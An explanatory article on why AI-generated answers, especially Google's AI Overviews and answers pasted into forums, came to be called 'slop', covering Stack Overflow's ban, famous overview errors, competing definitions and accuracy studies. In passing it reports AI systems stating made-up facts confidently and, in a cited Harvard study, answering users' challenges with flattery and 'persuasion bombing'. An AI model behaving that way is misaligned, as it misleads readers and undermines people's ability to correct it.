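# How AI-generated answers came to be judged as slop that wastes time and misleads readers

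## How AI answers reached the web and came to be called slop

An AI answer is a language model's written reply to a question. Language models are the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Readers find these answers in three places. Google shows one, called an AI Overview, above the links on many of its results pages. Chatbots give them to people who ask questions directly. People also paste chatbot replies under other people's questions on forums and in workplace chats. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google released AI Overviews to the general public in the United States in May 2024. That same month "slop", a word for pig feed and kitchen waste, caught on as a disparaging name for bad or unwanted AI material, and critics have applied it to AI answers ever since.

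### How a language model writes an answer

A developer first trains the model on a huge quantity of text, much of it from the web. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it can estimate well, for any stretch of text, what is likely to come next. To answer a question, software gives the question to the model, which outputs a probability for every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could follow. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and gives the lengthened text back to the model. This loop repeats until the model outputs a marker that means "stop". Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, from December 2022, describes the process in a single line as predicting the next word from the training data and the words so far. Developers have since added a great deal of further training, but models still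 produce answers through this loop.

The loop generates text without looking anything up. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" gets a high probability because the training text often connected the two. If the user asks what year a minor railway bridge opened, the training text may have contained almost nothing about it, leaving a dozen years about equally likely. The loop can still produce a year, in the same even prose. A statement made up in this way is usually called a hallucination. A model can also write that it doesn't know, and how often it does so depends on its training.

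With retrieval, the software runs a search before the model starts writing, then adds passages from the pages it finds to the question. The model still writes word by word, but those passages influence which words are most likely to come next. The answer can therefore cover recent news and include links for readers to check. Google built AI Overviews this way, and describes it as using a customised version of its Gemini model in tandem with the systems that rank web pages. In *AI Overviews*, a post published about two weeks after the launch, Google wrote that the feature shows only information that top results back up, and so generally doesn't "hallucinate" as other products might. Google attributed the feature's mistakes to misread queries, misread nuances on web pages, or a shortage of good pages on the subject.

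That is a fair description of the trade-off. Retrieval gives the model source material to work from, but the answer inherits any faults in it. Many chatbots now search the web too, so the technical distinction Google drew in 2024 between overviews and chatbots is less clear.

The remaining difference is whether the reader asked for an AI answer. Somebody who opens a chatbot has chosen the tool, worded the question, and can push back if the reply looks odd. Somebody who searches Google may get an AI overview whether or not they wanted one. The reader of a pasted answer is in the worst position. They asked people, and the reply appears under a person's name, but they can't tell which model wrote it, what the poster typed in, or whether the poster read the result before posting it.

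### Stack Overflow's ban

The first large fight over AI answers was about people pasting them into Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer one another's questions and vote on the results. Volunteers had run the site since 2008, and people began posting ChatGPT's answers there within days of its release. By 6 December 2022 the moderators had banned answers written with the chatbot, and the British programmer Simon Willison (2022) had copied the main paragraph of their notice onto his blog. That paragraph makes more or less the whole complaint that people later made about slop, though it doesn't use the word.

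The moderators wrote that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but "look like they might be good", and that anyone could produce them with very little work. Many of the people posting them lacked the expertise or willingness to check them. Users had posted thousands of these answers, and someone who knew the subject often had to read an answer closely to tell that it was bad. The volume had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who maintain the site's quality.

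Stack Overflow already had wrong answers, and its voting system existed to push them down. Wrong AI answers were harder to handle because they looked plausible, took little time to post and needed an expert to check them. The problem would be smaller if any one of these conditions were missing. Readers lose only a few seconds on an answer that looks wrong, few people will spend an hour writing a plausible wrong one, and the crowd can sort answers that anyone can test. Suppose that pasting an answer takes one minute and that an expert needs ten to find out whether it is right. One person pasting for an hour then makes ten hours of work for experts.

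An expert looking for the bad answers among those sixty has to read all sixty, whether thirty of them are bad or six. A better model reduces the moderators' work only once errors are so rare that they can safely stop reading. This is probably why the rule was based on a post's origin rather than its content. Vice reported that the moderators threatened sanctions against people who kept posting ChatGPT's output "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable".

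Members strongly supported Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the announcement received 5,249 net upvotes, the highest score any post had reached on the discussion site of the Stack Exchange network, to which Stack Overflow belongs. Other communities followed, and by April 2023 eighteen in the network had banned AI answers, according to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026).

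To enforce the ban, moderators needed a way to tell which answers were AI-generated, but on 29 May 2023 the company told them to stop using AI-detection tools. Many stopped moderating in protest, and by late June more than 70 percent of Stack Overflow's moderators had joined the strike. Scholtz and colleagues describe the company's move as overturning the ban, and the strikers saw it the same way. The reversal lasted only until August 2023, when the settlement that ended the strike let moderators remove posts that showed strong signs of AI authorship.

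The ban was announced as temporary but has remained in force. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which collected the policies of 40 platforms between April and June 2025, found that Stack Overflow's ban covered all content except user profiles. *SOGPTSpotter*, a February 2026 paper on a program for detecting ChatGPT's answers, also describes the ban as in force and reports that moderators removed suspected answers on the program's recommendation. The stated reasons for the ban have shifted a little. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* quotes a help document in which the site argues that its users expect human authors, and that anyone who wanted an AI answer "may already have sought one". The last argument would apply even if AI answers were never wrong.

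It is less clear whether such bans helped. Ma and colleagues compared, week by week, communities that banned AI answers with similar ones that didn't. After a ban, the number of questions rose by 13 percent on average, while the share that got an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3 percent. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so the study offers little evidence about programmers. *Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with a programming forum on Reddit. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow drew more upvotes, a sign that members thought them better, but people posted fewer questions and answers. The ban came within a week of ChatGPT's release, when programmers were also starting to take their questions straight to the chatbot, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the two.

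Many programmers who objected to AI answers from strangers were evidently content to take their own questions to AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives the monthly count of new questions on Stack Overflow as 109,120 in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026. ChatGPT doesn't explain the site's whole decline, since the count had already dropped by nearly half from its peak of 207,169 in March 2014. But in the company's own 2026 survey, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces, 64 percent of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, and some said they came to verify what an AI had told them.

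### Google puts the answer first

Google's first version was the Search Generative Experience (SGE), a trial in Search Labs, where the company offers unfinished features. According to a Google help page, an experiment called "AI Overviews and more" then replaced SGE, and turning it off would not disable all AI Overviews. Google launched AI Overviews to the general public in the United States at its developer conference on 14 May 2024. 9to5Google (2024) reported that day that the overviews would push ordinary links down the page, sometimes out of view, and that users couldn't simply turn them off. Google instead offered a "Web" filter, which users can select after a search to see only links.

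Within days people were sharing screenshots of the feature's answers. For keeping cheese from sliding off a pizza, the advice was to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce", as Fortune (2024) recorded. A reporter who asked about eating rocks was told that the right ones contain minerals important for the body's health. Another answer described running with scissors as good cardio. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* adds an answer that put gasoline in spaghetti and a claim that just 17 American presidents were white and one was Muslim. Platformer's reporter also reproduced an answer that recommended eating one to three rocks a day, and traced the idea to The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

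The explanation from Google's head of search, Liz Reid, shows where retrieval breaks. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and hardly anybody had written about it seriously. Reid called this a "data void". The Onion had published a joke about it, which a maker of geological software had republished on its own website. The system found one of the very few pages on the subject and summarised it with a link. The glue answer came from a discussion forum, and MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* notes that some of the strange answers went back to decade-old comments that their writers had meant as a spoof.

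In the rocks case, each step worked roughly as designed, but the result was still absurd. Readers on The Onion's own site know they are reading satire, and a forum joke usually has other jokes around it. An overview removes that context and restates the content in the tone of an encyclopedia. A data void doesn't explain the errors about presidents, though, because the web has many sound pages about them. The closest explanation in Reid's post is that overviews misread the language of a page, which she said had happened in a small number of cases.

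Reid wrote that Google had made more than a dozen technical changes, and described a handful. Google improved its detection of nonsensical queries so that they would not bring up an overview. It cut back the use of satire and of forum posts that could give misleading advice. It also restricted overviews on queries where they had not proved helpful, and added further limits for health queries. In a defence that retellings tend to omit, Reid pointed out that many of the worst screenshots were fakes, including ones about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant.

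Her two reassuring claims deserve less weight. The first was that overviews broke Google's content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. Those policies cover material such as harmful or obscene content, and a factual mistake doesn't necessarily break them, so the figure doesn't measure how often overviews were wrong. The second was that overviews were "on par with" featured snippets in accuracy, but she gave no accuracy figure for either. Featured snippets are an older feature that shows a passage from a web page. Some reporters were unimpressed by the post, and 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* discussed it under the heading of Google's excuses.

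Google's fixes only partly worked. After it had blocked the original glue queries, a developer searched for how much glue to add to pizza and got the advice again. This time, 9to5Google reported, the overview cited news articles about the first mistake. In April 2025, Willison recounts in *40 posts tagged "slop"*, he typed in a saying he had just invented, "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", followed by the word "meaning". The overview explained that some forces are too powerful for individual efforts to stop, discussed the symbolism of the swan, and attached unrelated links. Google had set out to catch nonsensical queries like this one. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the claim that overviews generally don't make things up, since there was no web page to misread and the model made up the meaning itself.

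Google still counts the overviews as a core feature, like its knowledge panels (fact boxes), and tells users in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that they cannot turn such features off. In October 2026, Corbett (2026) could offer only workarounds in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*. A month later, Tangermann (2026) complained in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* that there was still no off switch, by then using "AI slop" as a routine description.

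### Where the word came from

The word "slop" was used for AI material before the overviews appeared. According to the entry *AI slop* on Kris Yotam's wiki, people on 4chan, Hacker News and YouTube used it as in-group slang for low-grade AI material, apparently in reaction to the image generators of 2022. Other terms included "AI garbage", "AI pollution" and "AI-generated dross". "Slop" later appeared in print. *Word* (O'Toole, 2024), a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites Robert Evans, who in Rolling Stone on 27 January 2024 described "synthetic information" as the fancy term for AI-generated slop.

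O'Toole's next and most important citation is a post on X from 6 May 2024, in which a user named @deepfates wrote of watching "slop" become a term of art in real time and predicted that it would enter the dictionary as "spam" had done for unwanted email. @deepfates had probably seen a post by another user, Gabe, who shared a screenshot of SGE and complained that every Google search now began with "a wall of LLM [large language model] slop", useless and half a screen tall. One Man and His Blog's *Stop the Slop* credits Gabe's post with changing the language and prints the @deepfates remark after it as evidence that the word had resonated, but it doesn't state outright that @deepfates was quoting Gabe.

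Two days after the @deepfates post, Willison's *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024) adopted the word and defined it. Six days later, Google launched AI Overviews across the United States, and one of its answers recommended putting glue on pizza. The word had very possibly been coined afresh for this kind of AI text on a results page. By June, a New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *First came 'spam'. Now, with AI, we've got 'slop'* (2024), was using the pizza answer as its opening example. GZERO Media's *We're having AI slop for dinner* listed bad AI Overviews alongside fake landscape photographs on Facebook, but added that not all generative AI is slop. The entry on Kris Yotam's wiki also partly attributes the word's rise that spring to Google's AI responses.

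Dictionary publishers recognized the word a little later. Oxford chose "brain rot" over "slop" as its word of the year for 2024, and Merriam-Webster chose "slop" in December 2025.

### Three definitions

People who argue about whether AI answers are slop often mean different things by the word, and they disagree about more than wording. Merriam-Webster defines slop as "digital content of low quality", usually produced in quantity by means of AI. Willison defines it as AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". In March 2026 he quoted a Bluesky user called Neurotica, who defined it as content that takes "more human effort to consume than it took to produce". These definitions give quite different results for the three kinds of answer.

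| Definition | AI Overview | Chatbot reply | Pasted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality (Merriam-Webster) | Slop if it is bad | Slop if it is bad | Slop if it is bad |
| Unrequested and unreviewed (Willison) | Slop even when correct, unless typing a query counts as a request | Not slop, however bad | Slop unless the poster checked it |
| More effort to consume than to produce (Neurotica) | Slop, read literally | Slop, read literally; not slop if the definition needs a sender and a recipient | Slop if the poster passed it on unread |

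By the dictionary's definition, whether something is slop depends only on the quality of the text. A clear, correct overview isn't slop, no matter who asked for it or who pasted it. This is the definition under which evidence of errors and padding can settle the question, at least in principle, though someone still has to decide how bad a text must be to count as slop.

Willison's definition is closer to a rule of manners. In the 2024 post, he describes himself as a keen user of language models and calls it rude to share unreviewed AI content with other people. He defines slop as content that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". The same paragraph can therefore be fine for the person who requested it and slop when sent to a colleague who didn't, because the definition depends on how the text is produced and shared.

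AI Overviews are hard to classify under Willison's definition of slop, which depends on whether content was requested and whether it was reviewed. Google can argue that a person who types "how many rocks should I eat" has requested an answer, and that nobody separately requests knowledge panels either. A critic can reply that the person requested search results. The lack of an off switch supports the critic, at least for users who would turn overviews off. The review test is easier to apply. Google tests the system and removes overviews that break its policies, but with billions of queries a day, no person reads each overview before it appears. Willison doesn't always apply both tests. In 2025 he learned that researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum. He called it "grade A slop" while granting that humans had reviewed every comment, and emphasised the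 lack of disclosure.

Taken literally, the effort definition is too broad. Reading almost anything takes longer than typing a prompt, so nearly all AI text would qualify, however useful it is to the reader. Neurotica's example of a coworker who forwards raw Gemini output, disrespecting the value of the recipient's time, suggests a narrower and better definition, in which one person saves effort by leaving the work to another. That covers a pasted answer unless the poster has done some work on it, but not an ordinary chatbot reply, where the person who typed the prompt is also the reader.

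Forums had independently reached a similar view. In a discussion on the Python language's forum, *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, one member objected to people pasting AI output whole, just as he objected to pasted pages of search results, but wouldn't mind if someone asked an AI, judged the output and rewrote it in their own words. In the code of conduct for its user forum, the software company Grafana tells members not to post AI content they haven't verified or tested, and calls repeated low-quality, misleading or unverified posts "AI slop". Stack Overflow's moderators had made essentially the same argument in 2022, three years before the effort definition appeared.

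In everyday use, people apply the word "slop" more loosely than Willison's or Neurotica's definition allows. In March 2025 Willison quoted the writer Thane Ruthenis on Deep Research, a chatbot feature that writes long reports on request. Ruthenis at first found the reports dense and intelligent, unlike the usual slop, but later concluded that most of the content was "just AI slop underneath anyway". The dictionary's definition fits this complaint best of the three, because Ruthenis had asked for the reports and nobody had pasted them anywhere.

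## Three views of AI answers

People who argue in public about AI answers mostly hold one of three views. Critics think the answers mislead readers, create extra work for them and reach people who never wanted AI answers. Defenders think most answers are right, and that the answers keep improving and are better than what people had before. Willison and some other programmers find the tools useful and blame the people who pass on output without reading it. Few of these people fit neatly into one group. Willison has called AI Overviews "the worst form of AI-assisted search", and the broadcasters who publish damning studies of chatbots also want the tools to succeed.

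### The case against AI answers

Critics often start with how developers build language models. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, calls the models "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci used the same phrase in a New York Times column of 30 June 2026, which Dorf on Law's *AI v. J.D.* (2026) quotes. Klein argues that developers tune models for speed, helpfulness, user satisfaction and finished tasks, and that tuning for anything except truth makes them somewhat less truthful. According to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), the human ratings that developers use in training also reward answers that seem confident. If so, readers can learn very little from an answer's tone about whether it is right.

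This argument is about why the answers are wrong and doesn't show how often this happens. Plausible statements about well-documented subjects, such as the capital of Australia, are usually also true.

Klein isn't reassured by falling error rates, because most of the problem is still out of sight. Axios adds that people might stop checking altogether once answers are right often enough. Suppose ten answers in every hundred are wrong, and readers check half of all answers and catch every error they check. Five errors get through. If a better model gets only six wrong but readers stop checking, all six get through, which is worse than before. If it gets four wrong, readers are better off even without checking. Better models therefore leave readers worse off only if the share of unchecked answers grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks, which is possible but needs evidence.

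Checking also takes time, which critics count against the tools. If an answer saves a reader four minutes over opening links but takes five to check, a reader who checks it loses a minute. The reader can keep the four minutes only by accepting whatever risk the answer carries. Axios expects overloaded workers to skimp on checking, and mentions a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to validate AI text mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

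Public broadcasters have made the complaint as institutions. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. The union's deputy director general, Jean Philip De Tender, called the failings "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual" in the press release from the EBU (2025). He also warned that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all", as quoted in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. In a signed statement in the EBU and BBC report, De Tender and the BBC's Pete Archer recognise improvement since the BBC's first research but still find the level of errors alarming, and they ask developers to do more to warn people that answers may be wrong. The union's members are also pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, DW reported.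 Broadcasters have a stake in this, since the assistants summarise their journalism and may draw away their audience. Their method of counting errors therefore deserves a close look, though their stake alone doesn't show that the count is wrong.

People who search Google can't decline the AI overviews, a complaint that would remain even if every answer were right. In November 2026 this became a political fight. Google said that students using its software at school would lose Google Search unless their school system also gave them access to AI tools, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). A school that doesn't want its students to see overviews therefore loses the search engine altogether, as Carrillo's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) reported. Tangermann reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called this "extortion" and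 that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, objected to any corporation dictating how the city teaches its children.

Google answered that it was giving schools "more choice, not less". It also promised that overviews in schools would take students through a problem step by step rather than give them quick answers to schoolwork. This promise is odd because quick answers are the feature's selling point. It addresses the worry that students will skip the thinking, but it doesn't help schools that want the feature off. Merod (2026) reports in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* that pushback from district leaders and policymakers was still growing by 1 December. Website owners have got further than schools. Under pressure from Britain's competition regulator, Google has given a small group of British sites a way to opt out of AI Overviews, and Android Authority reports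 that it plans to extend the control worldwide after testing.

Critics also worry about readers who have no reason to suspect that an answer needs checking. A regional court in Munich addressed this in a ruling on 28 May 2026. For certain searches, AI Overviews had tied two publishers to scams and subscription traps. One overview began by confirming that the company was known for dubious practices, then listed warning signs and tips. The system had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

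Google argued at the hearing that users could open the links, and that people generally know not to trust AI output blindly. The court rejected this and issued a temporary injunction. It treated the overview as Google's own self-contained statement, which gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges reasoned that a speaker doesn't normally escape liability just because the audience could have looked the matter up. They also noted that if everybody recognised overviews as unreliable, the feature would lose much of its value.

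That point also applies outside German law. Google offers overviews to spare people the work of reading sources. It defends them by saying that people can read the sources, but readers who do so lose most of the benefit.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains why the court didn't extend search engines' legal protection to AI overviews. Earlier German rulings had exempted search engines from monitoring everything they link to, because the internet would be unusable without search engines. Links already make the web navigable, so the court considered overviews an extra for which Google is responsible. In June 2026 Google pointed out that the decision was not yet final. The decision also concerns false statements about two businesses, so it doesn't show how good AI answers are in general.

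The bleakest view is that AI answers will get worse. In *Your AI butler will serve you "factslop"*, the media consultant Katya Gorchinskaya expects this to happen as the answers draw readers away from the newsrooms whose reporting they depend on, leaving people with something to sell or a cause to push as the main suppliers of new text. She describes asking journalists and diplomats at a conference in Warsaw whether they had ever looked up a fact with AI and acted on it without going to the primary source. Most raised their hands, even though they handle information for a living. A show of hands is weak evidence, and acting on an unchecked answer does no harm when the answer is right.

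### The case for them

In its statement on the Munich ruling, which The Decoder published, Google defended its overviews by saying that the "overwhelming majority" of responses provide accurate information. It added that overviews can miss context or misinterpret a page, just as traditional results can. The court rejected that comparison, roughly because a list of links can't misinterpret a page. Google is blunter on its help page, where it writes that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place. Its position is reasonable if readers can tell which questions are important enough to check, because they can then get fast answers to the rest.

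Defenders also compare AI answers with the web pages they replaced. Domus' *How's Google's AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024) summed up the promise at the launch that year as an end to trawling through poor pages, hunting for one paragraph in a long text and picking through Reddit threads. Many publishers write pages to rank well in search and earn their money from advertising, so they have little reason to get to the point. Somebody who wants the cooking time for a chicken may have to scroll past several adverts and an essay on Sunday lunch, and even a padded overview can be shorter than that. A critic may reply that Google ranks those pages and sells many of the adverts, and is now taking credit for fixing a problem it helped to create. That objection has some merit, but the reader still gets the cooking time sooner.

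The error rates that make headlines can be challenged because some are old and others come from questions that few people ask. Fortune (2025) described a Columbia University study in which most AI search tools were more likely to give a wrong answer than to admit their limits, but the study tested the tools of March 2025. Willison's invented proverb about the swan exposed a real fault, but hardly anyone looks up sayings they have just made up.

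An error rate also means little without knowing how often people get the same questions wrong. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* reports that even professional fact-checkers often disagree with one another. Mike Caulfield, who writes about how to check claims online, found a case in which a respected fact-checking organisation had faulted Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, over the order of the prizes at the Nobel ceremony. Caulfield checked the agenda and then the video, and found that Grokipedia was right. He added that he was not endorsing Grokipedia. One case can't show that fact-checkers are generally unreliable, but it shows why error counts need checking too.

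Caulfield has also argued that people give up on an answer too early. Willison, in *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"*, recounts his example from September 2025, in which AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, usually identified a misleading photograph correctly but sometimes got it wrong. When asked for the evidence for and against the photo being real, the model was noncommittal at first but then concluded that it was fake. Caulfield argued that the first, mistaken answer accurately summarised web pages that were wrong, rather than inventing a claim, and that the remedy was to make the model look further.

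The advice is sound for a reader who already has doubts, but someone who believes the first answer won't ask for the evidence against it. The wording of the follow-up matters as well. Axios describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group professionals challenged a model's mistakes and got "persuasion bombing" in return. The harder they pushed, the more the model used flattery and similar techniques. This fits Caulfield's recommendation that people investigate further with a model rather than argue with it. He also thinks platforms should nudge them to do so.

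Many defenders expect the faults to shrink, and some research supports them. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models' accuracy at judging claims more than tripled on average when researchers gave them summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The researchers concluded that a lack of the right information limits models more than poor reasoning does. That is encouraging, although the summaries came from people who had already done the fact-checking.

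Chatbots don't always pick up accurate information published on the open web. The British charity Full Fact questioned several chatbots before and after it published corrections on the same subjects. After it published a correction about some AI-generated images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model used the charity's work to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models continued to give incorrect information.

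The best-known attempt to move past the word "slop" came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In *Looking Ahead to 2026*, on his blog sn scratchpad, he wrote that "we need to get beyond the arguments of slop vs sophistication". He wanted people to think of AI as a support for human abilities rather than a substitute for them, and argued that what matters is how people apply a model, however powerful it is. GamesRadar's *Microsoft CEO resorts to blogging in defense of AI*, which dates the post to 29 December 2025, replied that this is what someone tired of losing the argument would write. Critics of AI overviews could accept most of Nadella's post, because he didn't discuss search answers or claim that AI text is accurate, and he conceded that AI's abilities are uneven and that it still has to earn society's permission.

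A sharper objection to the word "slop" is that it lets people dismiss a text without reading it. A correct and useful paragraph is still correct and useful if a model wrote it. People who write English poorly can now set out a good argument in good English with a model's help, and a reader who rejects anything that sounds like a machine will reject their work too. The objection is fair when someone is judging a particular text, but weaker when a reader has ten minutes to sort through sixty answers and can't read each one carefully.

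Defenders can also cite the number of users. Android Authority reports that Google has announced more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over a billion for AI Mode. The AI Overviews figure is weak evidence of what people want, because Google shows overviews whether or not people ask for them. The AI Mode figure is better evidence, because people usually enter it by choosing to ask a follow-up question.

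### Useful tools, careless sharing

Willison set out the third view in the May 2024 post in which he took up the word "slop". He was a keen user of AI, but wrote that he would not publish slop himself because "I attach my name and stake my credibility on the things that I publish". On this view, whether a person has read the text and will answer for it matters more than how good the model is.

In *It's rude to show AI output to people*, the software engineer Alex Martsinovich proposes etiquette for sharing AI output. Writing used to take longer than reading, so a text's existence showed that somebody had spent time on it. He calls this evidence "proof-of-thought". AI text takes so little effort to produce that it no longer provides this evidence, and a person who forwards a model's answer under their own name falsely suggests that they put thought into it. Martsinovich would allow people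 to pass on AI output if they have adopted it as their own or if the recipient has agreed to receive it. He objects to pasting in what ChatGPT said, but would accept mentioning a helpful chat with ChatGPT and offering to send the log, because the other person can say no.

Other programmers have arrived at similar rules from their own work. Bedor, in *If You are Asking for Human Attention, Demonstrate Human Effort*, grants that an AI with access to a company's code and documents often produces useful material. But he objects to forwarding it raw: "If I can have a robot say something, so can you." The recipient could have asked the same model, so the sender adds something only by contributing judgement or knowledge of the situation. The blog Elided Branches asks people to edit AI-generated work, break it into manageable pieces and be able to explain it, out of respect for their colleagues'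 time. The campaign page *Stop Sloppypasta* appeals to self-interest instead, arguing that people who share raw output lose credibility and understand less of their own work.

These rules are all hard to apply because nobody can see whether a sender has read a text. Communities have had to rely on things they can observe instead, and Willison has collected several examples. The Reddit debating forum r/changemyview bans AI-generated comments, and Stack Overflow bans AI-generated answers. A narrower Wikipedia guideline from November 2025 forbids using language models to write new articles from scratch. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the software project curl, announced in May 2025 that anyone reporting a security flaw would have to state whether they had used AI, and that he would instantly ban people whose reports his team judged to be slop. He compared the flood of such reports to an attack on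 the project. A year later the programmer Armin Ronacher asked people reporting faults in a program called Pi to cut their reports down to the command they ran, what they expected, what happened, and the exact error.

Bans on AI text also exclude people who reviewed what they posted, and only honest people will follow a disclosure rule. Ronacher's approach looks the most promising. Under it, people report the few facts they observed themselves and leave out the guesses about causes that a model would add. But the approach suits fault reports better than answers, because someone answering a question is supposed to explain.

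A larger objection is that Google also gives people text that nobody has reviewed. If it is rude to paste one unread answer into a colleague's chat, it is hard to see why publishing millions of them is acceptable. In December 2024 Willison searched Google for "encanto 2" and got an overview describing a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* that didn't exist, based largely on a fan-fiction site. He blamed Google's system for failing to allow for sources like that. In June 2026 he quoted approvingly from *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, in which Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcomed the Munich ruling. They argue that a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries by writers it had hired, so excusing it when AI writes the summaries would reward it for replacing the writers. They mention Air Canada, which a court held to a discount its chatbot had promised. They also accept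 that liability could make some AI products commercially unworkable.

Google could reply that testing the system is the only review possible at its scale. The legal idea behind this has some merit. Vetrugno argues that a company's board can be accountable for an AI system without understanding every output, so long as it has the means to control the system. But if testing a system counts as review, the colleague who pastes an unread answer can say that the model's developer has already reviewed it. If review requires reading each text, greater accuracy can't make an overview acceptable under Willison's test unless a search counts as a request. Martsinovich's second condition, consent, offers a way around this problem. On this view, an off switch would help Google's case more than another improvement in accuracy, because people could refuse the overviews, and those who left them on could hardly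 complain that nobody had asked them.

### Where the three views part

Four questions of fact divide these people, and each camp has something to lose on them.

All three views are affected by how often the answers are wrong. If errors are rare on the questions people ask, critics will have to stop calling the answers generally unreliable and argue instead that even rare errors do damage. If errors are frequent, Google will have to withdraw its "overwhelming majority" claim. Willison's rule would still hold in either case, but if reviewers almost never found anything to correct, its supporters would have to admit that reviewing had become mostly a courtesy. Critics and Google also need to agree on what to count as an error. An answer that faithfully repeats a mistaken web page gives the reader wrong information, even if the model invented nothing. A true statement that the linked pages don't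 support is a different kind of fault.

Defenders and critics disagree about time partly because defenders are thinking of the person who asks a question and skips the search, while critics are thinking of the person who has to check the answer. Defenders would have to concede the point if checking regularly took longer than the search it replaced. If people often use the tools for trivial questions, critics would have to accept that many answers don't need checking. And if recipients often found pasted answers quicker than looking for themselves, Willison's side would have to accept that an unrequested answer can be a favour.

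The critics disagree about whether developers can train the faults out. Klein's argument suggests that they will last as long as developers tune models for anything besides truth. De Tender and Archer demand that developers "act now", so they evidently think developers can do something about the faults. If newer models answered "I don't know" instead of guessing, Klein's side would have to concede that a plausibility engine can be reliable enough in practice. If models improved at everything else but still guessed confidently, defenders could no longer treat the guessing as a temporary defect. Willison's side would then see the tools as useful mainly to people with the skill and patience to check the answers.

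Most of the other arguments depend on whether readers can judge the answers. Google advises readers to dig deeper and verify, which assumes they can judge at least well enough to know when to check. Caulfield's advice to ask again assumes the same. If readers can't tell, both defences fail for the people who most need them. Willison's position would also be weaker, because he considers a person who opened a chatbot safer than one who received a pasted answer, and choosing the tool does little to protect someone who can't spot its mistakes. If readers can judge well, critics will have to give up the claim that confident wording misleads them, and will be left objecting only to the time spent checking and the lack of a way to turn the answers off.

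## How often AI search summaries are wrong or unsupported

An AI Overview can give a wrong answer, cite pages that don't contain what it states, or repeat an error from a page. These faults don't always occur together. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a wrong answer that cited a correct source. When somebody asked Google what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview stated that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him.

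An error rate means little unless the reader knows which fault the researchers counted. Two studies from 2026 put the share of unsupported claims in AI Overviews at about a third and about a ninth, and both figures may be right if the studies counted different faults.

### The Oumi test

The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that makes tools for building AI models, to measure how accurate the overviews are. Oumi used SimpleQA, a test OpenAI published in 2024 that has more than 4,000 short factual questions with known answers.

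Oumi describes the test in a blog post. Software typed each question into Google through an automated browser and tried several more times if no overview appeared. It expanded the overview, took a screenshot and converted the picture to text. Then it opened the pages the overview cited and copied the passages its links pointed to. One of OpenAI's models compared the overview's answer with the known answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the copied passages supported each sentence of the overview. Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Each round covered 4,326 searches.

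Between the October and February rounds, the share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 percent. The share of these correct answers not fully supported by their cited sources also rose, from 37 to 56 percent. Overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54 percent of the total (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40 percent (0.91 × 0.44), close to the 39 percent that Oumi reports for February. After the upgrade, readers who followed the links could fully confirm fewer of the answers. Oumi suspects newer models that reason at length add more unsupported statements, but it didn't test this.

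Full support is a strict standard, because an overview fails if even one of its claims is unsupported. Of the individual claims, 67 percent were supported. If an overview makes three claims and each independently has a 67 percent chance of being supported, all three will be supported only about 30 percent of the time.

Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if other statements in it were false. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions one that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date. If the question asked for his age, that overview counts as correct. The share of overviews with no false statements is therefore lower than 91 percent, but Oumi didn't measure it.

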